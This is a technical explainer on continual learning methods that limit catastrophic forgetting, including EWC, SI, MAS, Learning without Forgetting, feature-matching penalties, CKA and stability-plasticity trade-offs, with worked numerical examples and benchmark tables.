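Dividing by the squared distance a weight moved makes SI's penalty match the rise in loss in simple cases. If a weight with curvature 9 moves 2 units to its optimum, the loss falls by 18. Dividing by 2² gives 4.5, and a penalty of 4.5 times the squared distance is exactly the loss added by moving the weight away again. SI measures the average curvature along the whole path, whereas EWC measures it only at the end. SI can also work without clear breaks between tasks. *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tested a variant that recalculates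 importance after every update.

*Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi et al., 2017) introduced MAS, which measures how much the size of the network's output vector changes when each weight changes slightly. This requires inputs but no correct answers, so a researcher can apply it to a network someone else has trained. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) notes that the inputs can even come from the new task.

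### Adding up importance over many tasks

Kirkpatrick and colleagues added a separate penalty for each old task, anchored at the weights reached at the end of that task. Huszár objected that this counts early tasks twice. Suppose a network has one weight, whose best value is 0 for task A and 1 for task B, and the tasks are equally important. Training on B with a penalty for A ends at 0.5, a fair compromise. During a third task, separate penalties anchored at 0 and 0.5 pull the weight towards 0.25, which favours A.

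Huszár's correction keeps one penalty, anchored at the latest weights, and sums the importances from all earlier tasks, so storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks. A version called online EWC does this and can also shrink the older importances at each new task. SI and MAS also anchor their penalties at the latest weights.

Huszár conceded that tuning the penalty strength for each task could hide the bias. The EWC team defended the original method in a 2018 reply, "The elastic weight consolidation penalty is empirically valid" (cited in *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights*, 2022). Later comparisons give each side some support. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) found almost no difference when the network knew which pair of digits it was choosing between. EWC reached 98.6% accuracy and online EWC reached 99.1%. *Elastic Weight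 Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) found a larger gap in a harder test, where a network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in five equal stages and had to distinguish among all of them. EWC finished with 17.8% accuracy and online EWC with 26.1%.

### Early results and a replication

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted MNIST, in which every task uses the same handwritten digits but shuffles their pixels in a different fixed way. A network trained on three of these tasks in sequence forgot the first when no penalty was used. An L2 penalty reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network did well on both old and new tasks.

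The team also trained a single network on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. With ordinary training, the total score stayed below 1 out of a possible 10. With EWC, the network learned several games, though its total was lower than that of ten separate networks, one for each game. EWC was not solely responsible for this result, because the network also had a few parameters specific to each game and replayed recent experience from the game it was learning.

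Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments and added rotated digits. Ordinary and L2 training reached about 95% validation accuracy during tuning. They settled on penalty strengths of 0.01 for L2 and 10,000 or 20,000 for EWC. EWC preserved performance on the first task best, though it sometimes did slightly worse on later ones. Over ten permutations, EWC clearly beat ordinary training only on the first task, but over ten rotations from 0 to 90 degrees, it did better both on the first task and overall.

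The replication did not fully match the original accuracy, and it exposed a problem with one of the original comparisons. The original stopping rule ended training on a task when error across all the tasks so far kept rising. In the replication, this happened after only two passes through the data for most tasks, because the network was forgetting earlier tasks. The rule itself was therefore limiting forgetting, so Loke and colleagues also trained for ten passes per task without it.

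Penalties on weight changes also reduced forgetting in other tests. Van de Ven and Tolias tested networks on ten permuted tasks without indicating which shuffle each input used, and measured accuracy of 78.5% without protection, 94.3% with EWC and 95.3% with SI. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) found that, in task-incremental learning, weighting the penalty by Fisher information worked significantly better than weighting all parameters equally.

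### The failure in class-incremental learning

These penalties do much worse when a network has to distinguish classes from different stages. van de Ven and Tolias measured final accuracy, in per cent, on both kinds of digit task:

| | Split digits, task-incremental | Split digits, domain-incremental | Split digits, class-incremental | Permuted digits, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 | 17.3 |
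| EWC | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| Online EWC | 99.1 | 64.3 | 20.0 | 33.9 |
| SI | 99.1 | 65.4 | 20.0 | 29.3 |
| All tasks together | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 97.6 |

On split digits in the class-incremental setting, all three methods scored about the same as a network that could recognize only the latest pair of digits. MAS did no better, scoring 19.5% in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018). Results on photographs were similar. When van de Ven and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks, EWC scored 76.3% in the task-incremental setting, close to the 76.8% of separate networks. In the class-incremental setting it scored 8.2%, compared with 7.7% for a network trained without protection and 49.8% for one trained on all the tasks together.

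As with other methods that only preserve old behaviour, the main reason is that the network never compares old classes with new ones. The output layer's bias towards new classes probably adds to the problem. If a researcher adds an output for cows to a network that has learned cats and dogs, the weights feeding that output had no importance for the old task, so the penalty leaves them free to change. The score for "cow" can then rise on every picture, including pictures of cats, without any change in a protected weight.

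One result in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* fits this explanation. On permuted digits, EWC scored 26.3% when outputs were added as classes arrived, but 92.0% when all outputs were present and trained from the start. In the second case, the weights of unused outputs would have some importance because they keep those classes' scores low. But the same change made no difference on split digits, so it is not always enough.

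Liu and Chang confirmed the failure in a 2026 retest with a modern image network trained from scratch. After five equal stages of CIFAR-100, SI scored 13.1%, EWC 17.8% and MAS 29.5%. A network that classified the latest stage perfectly and got everything else wrong would score 20%. After 20 stages of five classes each, EWC scored 5.5%, SI 8.0%, online EWC 11.5% and MAS 13.2%, and that same network would score 5%.

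### Errors in the importance estimates

Poor estimates of importance cause some of this failure. Many versions of EWC calculate the Fisher information using the correct label for each old example, instead of drawing labels from the model's predictions. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, the squared gradient for that class's score is 0.25. At a probability of 0.99, it is 0.0001. An example that the network has learned well therefore counts 1/2,500 as much as an uncertain one, even though later training can still make the network forget it. Drawing labels from the predictions reduces this ratio to about 25 in a two-class network, because the rare wrong labels produce large gradients.

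Liu and Chang fix the vanishing gradients by reversing the sign of every score when they calculate importance. A confident correct answer then looks like a confident mistake and produces a large gradient. Final accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 17.8% to 46.9% with five stages, and from 5.5% to 18.0% with 20. A network that knew only its latest stage could not reach those scores, so better importance estimates recover some of the accuracy that the missing comparisons seemed to rule out. MAS avoids vanishing gradients but gives high importance to weights that produce very negative scores. Those scores barely affect the prediction, so protecting the weights needlessly restricts new learning.

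In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) instead divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its gradient at the output, so that most examples count about equally. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of pictures in varied styles, by 2.0 percentage points over ordinary EWC, but made little difference on a set of language tasks. In a separate comparison on ImageNet-R, Liu and Chang's score reversal reached 56.9%, below ordinary EWC's 59.8%, so the large gains from score reversal may not carry over to other networks and datasets.

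Keeping only the diagonal causes errors of its own. Suppose the old input in the two-weight example were (1, 1), so that the old output depended only on the sum of the weights. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 would leave the old loss unchanged, while raising both by 1 would increase it by 2. A diagonal penalty of strength 1 is 1 for both changes, which is too high for the first and too low for the second.

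Richer approximations can keep some of these links between weights. Van de Ven and colleagues describe a Kronecker-factored version, which builds a larger matrix out of smaller ones. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a matrix that captures a single direction across all the weights. Such a matrix would be exact in the example above.

EWC also measures importance at only one setting of the weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested its importance estimates by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained on the Atari game Breakout. Noise aimed mostly at weights with low Fisher information did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the estimates were useful. But noise confined to directions that, according to the estimates, should not have mattered at all did just as much harm as noise aimed at the low-importance weights. They concluded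 that EWC underestimated the importance of some weights. Wiest adds that a fixed average of importance can hide a weight that matters only for a small subset of inputs, and cannot adjust as the network changes.

### Which data the estimates need

The original EWC paper did not explain exactly how to calculate the Fisher information, and researchers have since used several methods. Van de Ven (2025) compared five of them in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, using CIFAR-10 split into five tasks with a separate output layer for each.

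| How the Fisher information was calculated | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All old examples, every possible label | 84.9 |
| 500 old examples, every possible label | 84.6 |
| All old examples, one label drawn from the model | 83.8 |
| All old examples, correct label only | 83.3 |
| Correct labels, gradients combined in batches before squaring | 83.4 |
| No penalty | 69.5 |

Popular software libraries combine gradients in batches, which is fast but lets gradients of opposite sign cancel out. On split digits, batching required a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact calculation did. Van de Ven therefore advises against copying a penalty strength from another paper, and recommends saving time by using fewer examples instead of batching.

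A researcher who calculates the importances before deleting the old data can keep just those numbers and the old weights. But someone who downloads a trained model may have neither the importances nor the original data. They can't use SI, which requires a record of the training itself, but they can still use EWC or MAS with substitute inputs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues report that French and Chater similarly calculated a quadratic penalty from random inputs in 2002, but that the method was slow and researchers had applied it only to small models.

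van de Ven's result with 500 examples suggests that a modest number of generated ones could be enough, provided they resemble the old data. Generated labels bring a further risk if the calculation treats them as correct. When Wiest flipped 5% of the labels in a small two-class problem, those examples accounted for 78% of the total importance under ordinary EWC, and 5% under the corrected version. Drawing labels from the old model, or using MAS, avoids relying on the generator's labels.

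Neither method can make up for missing inputs. Suppose the old data contained both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but a generator produces only (1, 0). The second weight then appears to have no importance, so EWC leaves it unprotected. Similarly, if a language model's generated text contains no Welsh, the importance estimates will miss weights that matter only for Welsh.

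## How do penalties on changes in a network's outputs and features work?

Very different weights can produce the same behaviour. Suppose one network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, and another by 6 and then by 1. The weights (2, 3) and (6, 1) are about 4.5 apart, but both networks multiply every input by 6. An L2 weight penalty would discourage moving from the first to the second, even though the move would cause no forgetting. Moving from (2, 3) to (2, 4) is a much smaller step, but it changes the output from 6 times the input to 8 times.

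Large networks have the same freedom. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, took pairs of image classifiers trained from different random weights and connected the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through a single trained linear layer. The combined network often came close to the original accuracy.

Distance in weights can also be a poor guide to forgetting. In *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) trained a network on one task, then continued training it in two ways, either on all the tasks so far or on each new task alone. Only the network trained on each new task alone forgot, yet after five tasks its weights were closer to the first-task network's than the other network's weights were.

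A similarity penalty is a term added to the loss that grows as the network's outputs or internal features depart from those of the reference model. The weights can change freely as long as the penalised outputs or features stay the same.

### Learning without Forgetting

*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) introduced the best-known penalty on outputs, usually called LwF. It uses no data from earlier tasks. For example, a network that already classifies cats, dogs and birds would be trained to classify cows and horses from pictures of cows and horses alone.

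1. Run every new picture through the old network and record the probabilities it gives to "cat", "dog" and "bird".
2. Add a separate output layer for "cow" and "horse" with random weights, and train only that layer. This is the warm-up.
3. Train all the weights to predict the new labels, while keeping the three old outputs close to the recorded ones.

Apart from ordinary weight decay, the loss in the last step is

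$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda_o L_{\text{old}},\qquad L_{\text{old}}=-\sum_i p'_i\ln q'_i$$

where $p'$ and $q'$ are softened versions of the recorded probabilities $p$ and the current ones $q$:

$$p'_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},\qquad q'_i=\frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

The number $T$ is called the temperature. Li and Hoiem set it to 2, which means taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. They set $\lambda_o$ to 1 in most experiments.

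Here is a made-up example for one picture of a cow:

| | Cat | Dog | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded from the old network | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Recorded, softened | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Current network | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Current network, softened | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.19 |

The old-task loss is 0.89. Its minimum is 0.77, when the two softened distributions match, and the difference of 0.12 is the KL divergence from the recorded distribution to the current one. Reducing the loss pushes the probability of "dog" back up and the other two down. None of the three answers is right for a cow, but the aim is only to keep the network's old response. Pseudorehearsal did much the same with random patterns instead of real pictures.

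Softening gives small probabilities more influence on the loss. "Bird" rises from 0.01 to 0.07 in the target, so the network also has to preserve its low estimate of the chance that the cow is a bird. However, Li and Hoiem tried three other ways of comparing the outputs, and the softened version was only slightly better.

Li and Hoiem started from networks trained on either ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs of objects, or Places365, a similar collection of scenes. They then added a new task, either identifying 200 bird species or recognising the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table gives percentage accuracy on the old task, then the new one.

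| | ImageNet, then birds | Places365, then birds | ImageNet, then digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old features frozen | 57.0 / 52.5 | 51.7 / 22.5 | 57.1 / 98.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.9 / 57.0 | 43.3 / 35.8 | 47.0 / 99.3 |
| LwF | 54.7 / 57.7 | 47.9 / 34.8 | 49.8 / 99.3 |
| Old and new data together | 55.3 / 56.6 | 50.2 / 36.3 | 57.0 / 99.3 |

When the first task was ImageNet and the second was birds, LwF did nearly as well as training on both datasets. When the first task was scenes, it prevented a little over half of the forgetting. When the second task was handwritten digits, it prevented only about a quarter, while training on both datasets prevented almost all of it. Li and Hoiem had expected this failure, because digits reveal little about how the network responds to photographs of objects.

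"Learning without Forgetting" also compared its method, LwF, with an L2 penalty on the shared weights, at several strengths of each. LwF gave better combinations of accuracy on the old and new tasks. The paper's explanation is that many small changes in the weights can add up to a large change in the outputs, which an L2 penalty does not measure.

The warm-up partly explains the mild forgetting in the table. After ordinary fine-tuning on birds, ImageNet accuracy was 50.9% with the warm-up and 42.5% without it. The warm-up made much less difference to LwF, which scored 54.7% with it and 53.5% without it. Forgetting was worse in VGG, a larger network, whose ImageNet accuracy fell by 8.2 points with LwF and 18.1 points with fine-tuning.

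Before each new task, LwF uses the latest network to record the old-task outputs again. These outputs include any errors introduced by earlier training, so errors can build up over a long sequence of tasks. On the sequence of ten CIFAR-100 tasks in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, LwF raised final accuracy on the first task from 20.8% to 36.2%, while replay of five stored pictures per class raised it to 52.1%. Researchers often use LwF as a weak baseline. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021) objects to this practice and argues that LwF is a solid method when the network is given the task's identity.

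### Matching internal features

A similarity penalty can also apply inside the network. Let $z'$ be the list of features that the reference model computes for an input just before its output layer, and $z$ the list from the network in training. The simplest penalty is the squared distance between them:

$$L_{\text{features}}=\|z-z'\|^2$$

*Less-forgetting Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2016) combined a penalty on changes in features with a frozen output layer for the old task. If the features and the output layer both stay the same, so do the outputs for the old task. Li and Hoiem tested this method with bird classification as the new task. It scored lower than LwF on the new task, by 2.6 points when the old task was ImageNet and by 1.7 when it was Places365. On the old task, it did worse than LwF for ImageNet and slightly better for Places365.

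Penalizing changes in a network's features can hurt if the old features were never good enough. In *Continual Learning of Object Instances*, Parshotam and Kilickaya (2020) trained networks from scratch to find pictures of the same car model, with a few car models arriving at a time. In five of six comparisons, the feature penalty did worse than retraining without any protection. On one dataset, a small network reached a retrieval score of 33.1 with the penalty, 46.3 without it and 68.7 when trained on all the cars together. The first batch covered only a tenth of the cars, so the penalty was probably preserving features that were still poor.

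Gu, Shim and Shkurti (2023), in *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection*, proposed a looser penalty. Backward Feature Projection (BFP) requires only that some linear transformation of the new features can recover the old ones:

$$L_{\text{BFP}}=\|Az-z'\|$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A$ along with the network. It starts from random values at each new task.

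Suppose the old network gives every cat the features (1, 0) and every dog (−1, 0). It was not trained on cows or horses, and gives them all (0, 0). The new network could separate them with the second feature, giving cows (0, 1) and horses (0, −1). The squared-distance penalty would be 1 for each cow or horse picture, because its features have moved. With BFP, a matrix that keeps the first feature and sets the second to zero maps both (0, 1) and (0, −1) back to (0, 0), so the penalty is zero, and cats and dogs remain separate.

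This works in general for any two classes that a straight boundary separates. Suppose the rule "$w^\top z'$ is greater than $b$" picks out the cats from the dogs in the old features. If $z'=Az$, then

$$w^\top z'=w^\top Az=(A^\top w)^\top z$$

so the same rule works on the new features with $A^\top w$ in place of $w$. The boundary still exists, but the output layer has to find it. BFP therefore preserves the information the old task needs without preserving the old answers, and Gu and colleagues combine it with replay of stored examples to keep the output layer up to date.

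Earlier tasks seemed likely to leave room for new features. In a network trained on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 together, about 80 of the 512 available directions in the features were enough for nearly full accuracy. With only 10 classes, about 10 were enough. Sequential training without protection against forgetting did not use more directions as classes arrived, so each new task displaced the directions that earlier ones had used.

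In the main tests, Gu and colleagues added BFP to DER++, a replay method that also penalises changes in the outputs on stored examples. Final class-incremental accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Dataset and number of stored pictures | DER++ | With exact feature matching | With BFP | All data together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 72.2 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 500 | 38.9 | 43.8 | 47.5 | 70.7 |
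| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | 52.7 | 56.6 | 57.9 | 70.7 |
| TinyImageNet, 4,000 | 41.2 | 42.4 | 43.4 | 59.6 |

On CIFAR-100 with 500 stored pictures, matching the features exactly gained 4.9 points, and allowing a linear change gained another 3.6. With 2,000 pictures, the extra gain from allowing a linear change shrank to 1.4 points. Replacing the matrix with a small nonlinear network did not consistently improve results. BFP also helped plain replay, but the gain on CIFAR-100 with 500 pictures was only 2.2 points.

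### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a score between 0 and 1 for how similar two sets of features are. Ramasesh and colleagues used it to find which layers change most when a network learns a new task. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. A researcher passes the same inputs through both networks and puts the features in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and one column per feature. After subtracting each column's average,

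$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\;\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Both Gu and colleagues and *Probing Representation Forgetting* print the formula with the norms in the denominator also squared. That is a mistake, because identical features would then generally not score 1.

CKA compares how two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another. If both place cats near dogs and far from trucks, in the same proportions, the score is high even if they use different neurons to do it. Suppose four inputs have the features (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Swapping the two features, or applying any rotation, leaves the CKA between the original and changed features at 1. Making the first feature three times as large lowers it to 0.78.

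Kornblith and colleagues wanted a score for comparing representations to change when features are stretched. A score that ignored every reversible linear change could not distinguish between representations once a layer had at least as many neurons as there were inputs. They also point out that stretching the features affects how a network learns afterwards. But it need not change the network's current output, since tripling a feature can be offset by dividing its output weight by three.

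These properties make CKA a questionable training penalty. If $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ were added to the loss, swapping the features in the example would incur no penalty, although an old output layer trained on the original order would give wrong answers. Stretching one feature would incur a penalty of 0.22, although a small adjustment to the output layer would undo the stretch. Csiszárik and colleagues consider CKA unsuitable as a direct objective for matching two networks, because rotations that leave it unchanged can ruin performance. A CKA penalty would at least need replay, or some other way of repairing the output layer, as BFP does.

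There is little direct evidence on whether keeping CKA high would reduce forgetting, and a published test is hard to find. Csiszárik and colleagues cut a trained ResNet in two, joined the halves with a linear layer that at first changed nothing, and trained that layer with a loss that rewarded lower CKA as well as correct classification. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy barely changed. For comparison, CKA averaged 0.92 between features from separately trained ResNets after a linear layer had matched them. The experiment had no second task, so it did not test forgetting.

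CKA has also been a poor guide to which layer needs protecting in at least one case. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) used it to find a layer whose features changed greatly during fine-tuning. Freezing that layer did not prevent the collapse in robustness, and the score fell from −38.1 to −50.1.

### When similarity and performance disagree

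A network can have a high CKA and still have forgotten earlier tasks. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared their two networks, one trained on all the tasks so far and one only on the latest, with the network from after the first task. CKA was roughly the same for both, although only one had forgotten the first task. They note that when training on each task is short, CKA changes little even if accuracy on earlier tasks drops sharply.

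*One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) found a more extreme case in LLaVA, a model that takes both text and images. Training it on text to stop answering harmful requests also made it refuse harmful requests in images. Their success rate fell from 86% to 1%, yet CKA for the image features was 0.95. The paper suggests that the change happened near the output, where a small shift in the boundary between answering and refusing can switch the model from one to the other.

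Low CKA can be just as misleading. *Probing Representation Forgetting* compared the CKA scores from Ramasesh and colleagues with the accuracy that a retrained linear classifier lost at each block of layers. The small loss described earlier, 5.7 points at the last block of a ResNet, came with a CKA of only 0.22. The block before it had a CKA of 0.31 and lost 1.1 points. A block of VGG had a much higher CKA, 0.66, but lost 6.1 points. Some early ResNet blocks became slightly more useful for the old task, but CKA cannot distinguish this from damage because it measures only the size of a change.

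Joining parts of two networks tests more directly whether features still work. Kalb and Beyerer (2022), in *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, fed the internal features of a retrained network into the remaining layers of its old version. The task was to label every pixel of a photograph. With EWC or MAS, two of the weight penalties described earlier, features from deep in the network still gave about 90% of the original score, compared with about 30% without protection. Yet the complete networks trained with EWC and MAS did badly on old classes, because preserving the deep features did not protect the final layers, which labelled many old objects as background.

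This test needs no connecting layer when one network started from the other, but without one it counts a harmless reordering of the features as a failure. A trained connecting layer can repair some of the damage. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that CKA and a stitching measure can differ considerably, and that CKA's values are harder to interpret.

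CKA can still be useful for comparing runs of the same model. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and measured how well it could still classify images in categories outside the new training. CKA after the first of six rounds of training correlated at 0.96 with the final result. The size of the weight changes was a less reliable predictor. Training only the last block at a high learning rate moved the weights more than training the whole model at a lower one, but kept 83.8% of the original ability, compared with 22.3% for the whole model. A drop in CKA could therefore be an early warning of forgetting, even if penalizing that drop would not be a good way to prevent it.

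### Which inputs the penalty covers

A similarity penalty applies only to the inputs on which it compares the two networks. In the earlier two-weight example, the weights start at (1, 0), and the new input (1, 1) should give 0. A penalty on changes in the output for the old input, (1, 0), protects only the first weight, so training can still reach the weights (1, −1). If the penalty uses the input (0, 1) instead, it protects only the second weight. Training then ends with the weights at (0, 0), and the output for the old input falls from 1 to 0.

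Using the new input would be no better, because the new task has to change the old output for (1, 1). LwF avoids this conflict by giving the new task its own output layer. But new inputs still protect old behaviour only to the extent that they use the same features as the old inputs, as the experiment with digits showed.

Kalb and Beyerer tested this more cleanly. Their network first learned 15 classes of object and then five more. In one version, old objects could appear in the new photographs, labelled only as background. In the other, no old objects appeared at all. LwF compared outputs only on the background pixels. Scores for the old classes and the background (the average overlap between the predicted and true areas, in per cent) were:

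| | Old objects reappear | Old objects never reappear |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| EWC | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| MAS | 30.6 | 35.6 |
| Replay of stored photographs | 42.2 | 48.2 |
| LwF | 44.4 | 35.9 |

LwF was the best method when old objects reappeared in new photographs, and the only one that did worse when they didn't. When a cow reappeared in the background, the old network could still recognise it, so training the new network to match that output helped it remember cows. The other methods lacked this benefit and were harmed by training that labelled the cow as background.

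Stored old inputs protect the old task more directly than new inputs do, but a small store covers only a small part of that task. New inputs are plentiful, but a strict penalty on them can preserve useless features. Gu and colleagues used CKA to measure how similar features stayed to their earlier versions. Exact feature matching kept similarity high on both old and new data. BFP kept it high on old data but let it fall on new data, where the old network had learned nothing worth keeping.

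Measurements of how much features change are also limited to the inputs tested. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared language models before and after fine-tuning, using a variant of CKA that looks at which inputs are close neighbours. Models trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 on random Wikipedia paragraphs. This is good evidence that the features for encyclopaedic prose changed little, but the features for computer code could have changed much more.

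Similarity penalties need inputs but no correct answers, because the reference model supplies the targets. Li and Hoiem suggested keeping a set of unlabelled images to represent the old tasks. Generated images could serve the same purpose when no real ones remain, and a language model can write its own text for a KL penalty. As with EWC's importance estimates, the penalty would do little to protect anything the generator leaves out. If the generated images are unrealistic, the network could match the old outputs on them perfectly and still change its answers on real photographs.

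## Does keeping old knowledge make a model worse at learning?

It often does, because a penalty on changing the model also discourages some of the changes that the new task needs. With no penalty, the model learns the new task freely but may forget the old one, and as the penalty gets stronger, the model changes less, until it hardly changes at all. Plotting the old-task error against the new-task error at each penalty strength gives a curve called a frontier.

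### Comparing whole curves

The earlier two-weight example compared EWC with an L2 penalty mainly at a strength of 1. Here are the results at three strengths, with the old loss first and the new loss second:

| Strength | L2 penalty | EWC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.822 / 0.008 | 1.366 / 0.112 |
| 1 | 1.156 / 0.250 | 0.125 / 0.425 |
| 10 | 0.038 / 0.826 | 0.011 / 0.744 |

At the same new loss, EWC always has a lower old loss than the L2 penalty. At a new loss of 0.744, for instance, the L2 penalty's old loss would be 0.087, about eight times EWC's. If each method is tested at only one strength, the conclusion depends on the strengths chosen. Testing L2 only at 10 and EWC only at 0.1 would suggest that L2 protects old knowledge far better, while testing both at 1 would suggest that EWC remembers better but learns worse.

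Using the same strength for both methods would not make the comparison fair, because the number means something different in each. In the replication described earlier, Loke and colleagues settled on 0.01 for L2 and at least 10,000 for EWC. A better test is to run each method at many strengths and check whether one method's curve lies below the other's. If a new method only reaches a different point on the old method's curve, it has traded some memory for learning, or the reverse. Varying the learning rate can trace a similar curve.

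### When a strong penalty blocks new learning

Shan and colleagues analyzed the effect of a very strong penalty in a model where two tasks share a hidden layer but have separate output layers. The penalty is an L2 term that discourages changes to the hidden weights. As its strength approaches infinity, training makes the smallest change to those weights that still fits every new training example. The outcome depends on the load, $\alpha$, which is the number of training examples per task divided by the number of hidden neurons.

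- If $\alpha$ is below 1, the new output layer can fit the examples by itself. The hidden weights stay fixed and the network forgets nothing.
- If $\alpha$ is between 1 and a critical value $\alpha_c$, the hidden weights have to change, but they change only in ways that the old output layer ignores. The network still forgets nothing. It also fits the new training examples perfectly, yet its error on new test examples grows without limit.
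- If $\alpha$ is above $\alpha_c$, the network partly forgets the old task and can generalise on the new one.

Shan and colleagues call the failure in the middle range "catastrophic anterograde interference". Its extent depends on how similar the tasks are:

$$\alpha_c=\frac{1}{\gamma_{\mathrm{sim}}^2}$$

The similarity $\gamma_{\mathrm{sim}}$ is 1 for identical tasks and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When the second task used the same digits with 5% of the pixels shuffled, similarity was 0.81 and the critical load was 1.51. With 15% shuffled, similarity fell to 0.56 and the critical load rose to 3.19. At a load of 3, under the same infinitely strong penalty, the network could therefore learn the second task with 5% of the pixels shuffled but not with 15%.

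A weaker penalty avoids the failure. Shan and colleagues varied the penalty's strength for two unrelated tasks, using fully shuffled digits at a load of 3. As the penalty rose, forgetting fell steadily and test error on the new task grew. At an intermediate strength, the error on each task was close to the error from learning that task alone. The hidden layer also grouped images from both tasks by label at that strength, whereas under an infinitely strong penalty it did so only for the first task.

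This experiment covered only unrelated tasks, so it does not directly show how the best penalty strength changes with task similarity. The results for infinitely strong penalties suggest that a stronger penalty can be used when tasks are similar, though it may also be less necessary. In networks with a single shared output layer, when tasks conflicted little, the penalty reduced forgetting less as the tasks became more similar.

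### Pulling the model towards two networks

Most penalties pull the model only towards its old self. Kim, Noci and colleagues, in *Achieving a Better Stability-Plasticity Trade-off via Auxiliary Networks in Continual Learning*, add a second pull towards a network that has learned the new task without restraint. Their method, Auxiliary Network Continual Learning (ANCL), first copies the old network and trains the copy on the new task alone. It then freezes this auxiliary network and trains the main one with the loss

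$$L=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\Omega(\theta;\theta_{\text{old}},\lambda)+\Omega(\theta;\theta_{\text{aux}},\lambda_a)$$

Here $\Omega$ is the penalty the original method uses. For EWC, both terms are squared distances between weights, scaled by importance. For Learning without Forgetting (LwF), both terms compare outputs. $\lambda$ controls the strength of the pull towards the old network, and $\lambda_a$ controls the pull towards the auxiliary one.

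In the two-weight example, this would only move EWC along its existing trade-off curve. Unconstrained training on the new task ends at (1, 1), and the penalty for moving away from that point is exactly $\lambda_a$ times the new loss. Setting $\lambda_a$ to 1 therefore doubles the weight on the new loss, which has the same effect as halving EWC's strength. Any better trade-off in a real network must come from its differences from this example.

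Kim and colleagues tested ANCL on CIFAR-100 in the task-incremental setting. Average final accuracy, in per cent, was:

| | 10 tasks | 10 tasks, with ANCL | 20 tasks | 20 tasks, with ANCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.0 | 62.5 |
| MAS | 60.6 | 64.4 | 59.4 | 60.7 |
| LwF | 78.9 | 79.4 | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| Feature penalty | 74.5 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 74.7 |

A model trained on all the tasks together scored 89.6% with ten tasks and 93.4% with twenty. In class-incremental tests, ANCL raised the scores of four methods that also replayed 20 stored pictures per class by 0.8 to 4.1 points.

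The team tuned $\lambda$ for each original method before adding the second penalty, so a poorly chosen value is unlikely to explain all the gains. But ANCL had an extra setting to tune, and the smallest gains were within the variation between three runs. The paper reports results at the best settings rather than whole frontiers. ANCL also requires training a second network for each new task.

*Flashback Learning* reduces that cost. Mahmoodi, Moghadam and colleagues (2025), in *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning*, train the old model on the new task for a small number of passes and save the result, called the primary model. They then return to the old weights and train for the remaining passes with the loss

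$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\alpha_s L_{\text{stable}}+\alpha_p L_{\text{plastic}}$$

The stable term pulls towards the old model, and the plastic term pulls towards the primary model. Unlike ANCL's auxiliary network, the primary model trains only briefly and keeps the original method's penalty. Training takes the same total number of passes as the original method but needs roughly twice the memory for stored models or other saved information.

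When both terms are squared differences in outputs, together they pull each output towards a weighted average of the two models' outputs:

$$\frac{\alpha_s f_{\text{old}}+\alpha_p f_{\text{primary}}}{\alpha_s+\alpha_p}$$

If the old model outputs 0.2, the primary model outputs 0.8, and the stable term is three times as strong, the target is 0.35.

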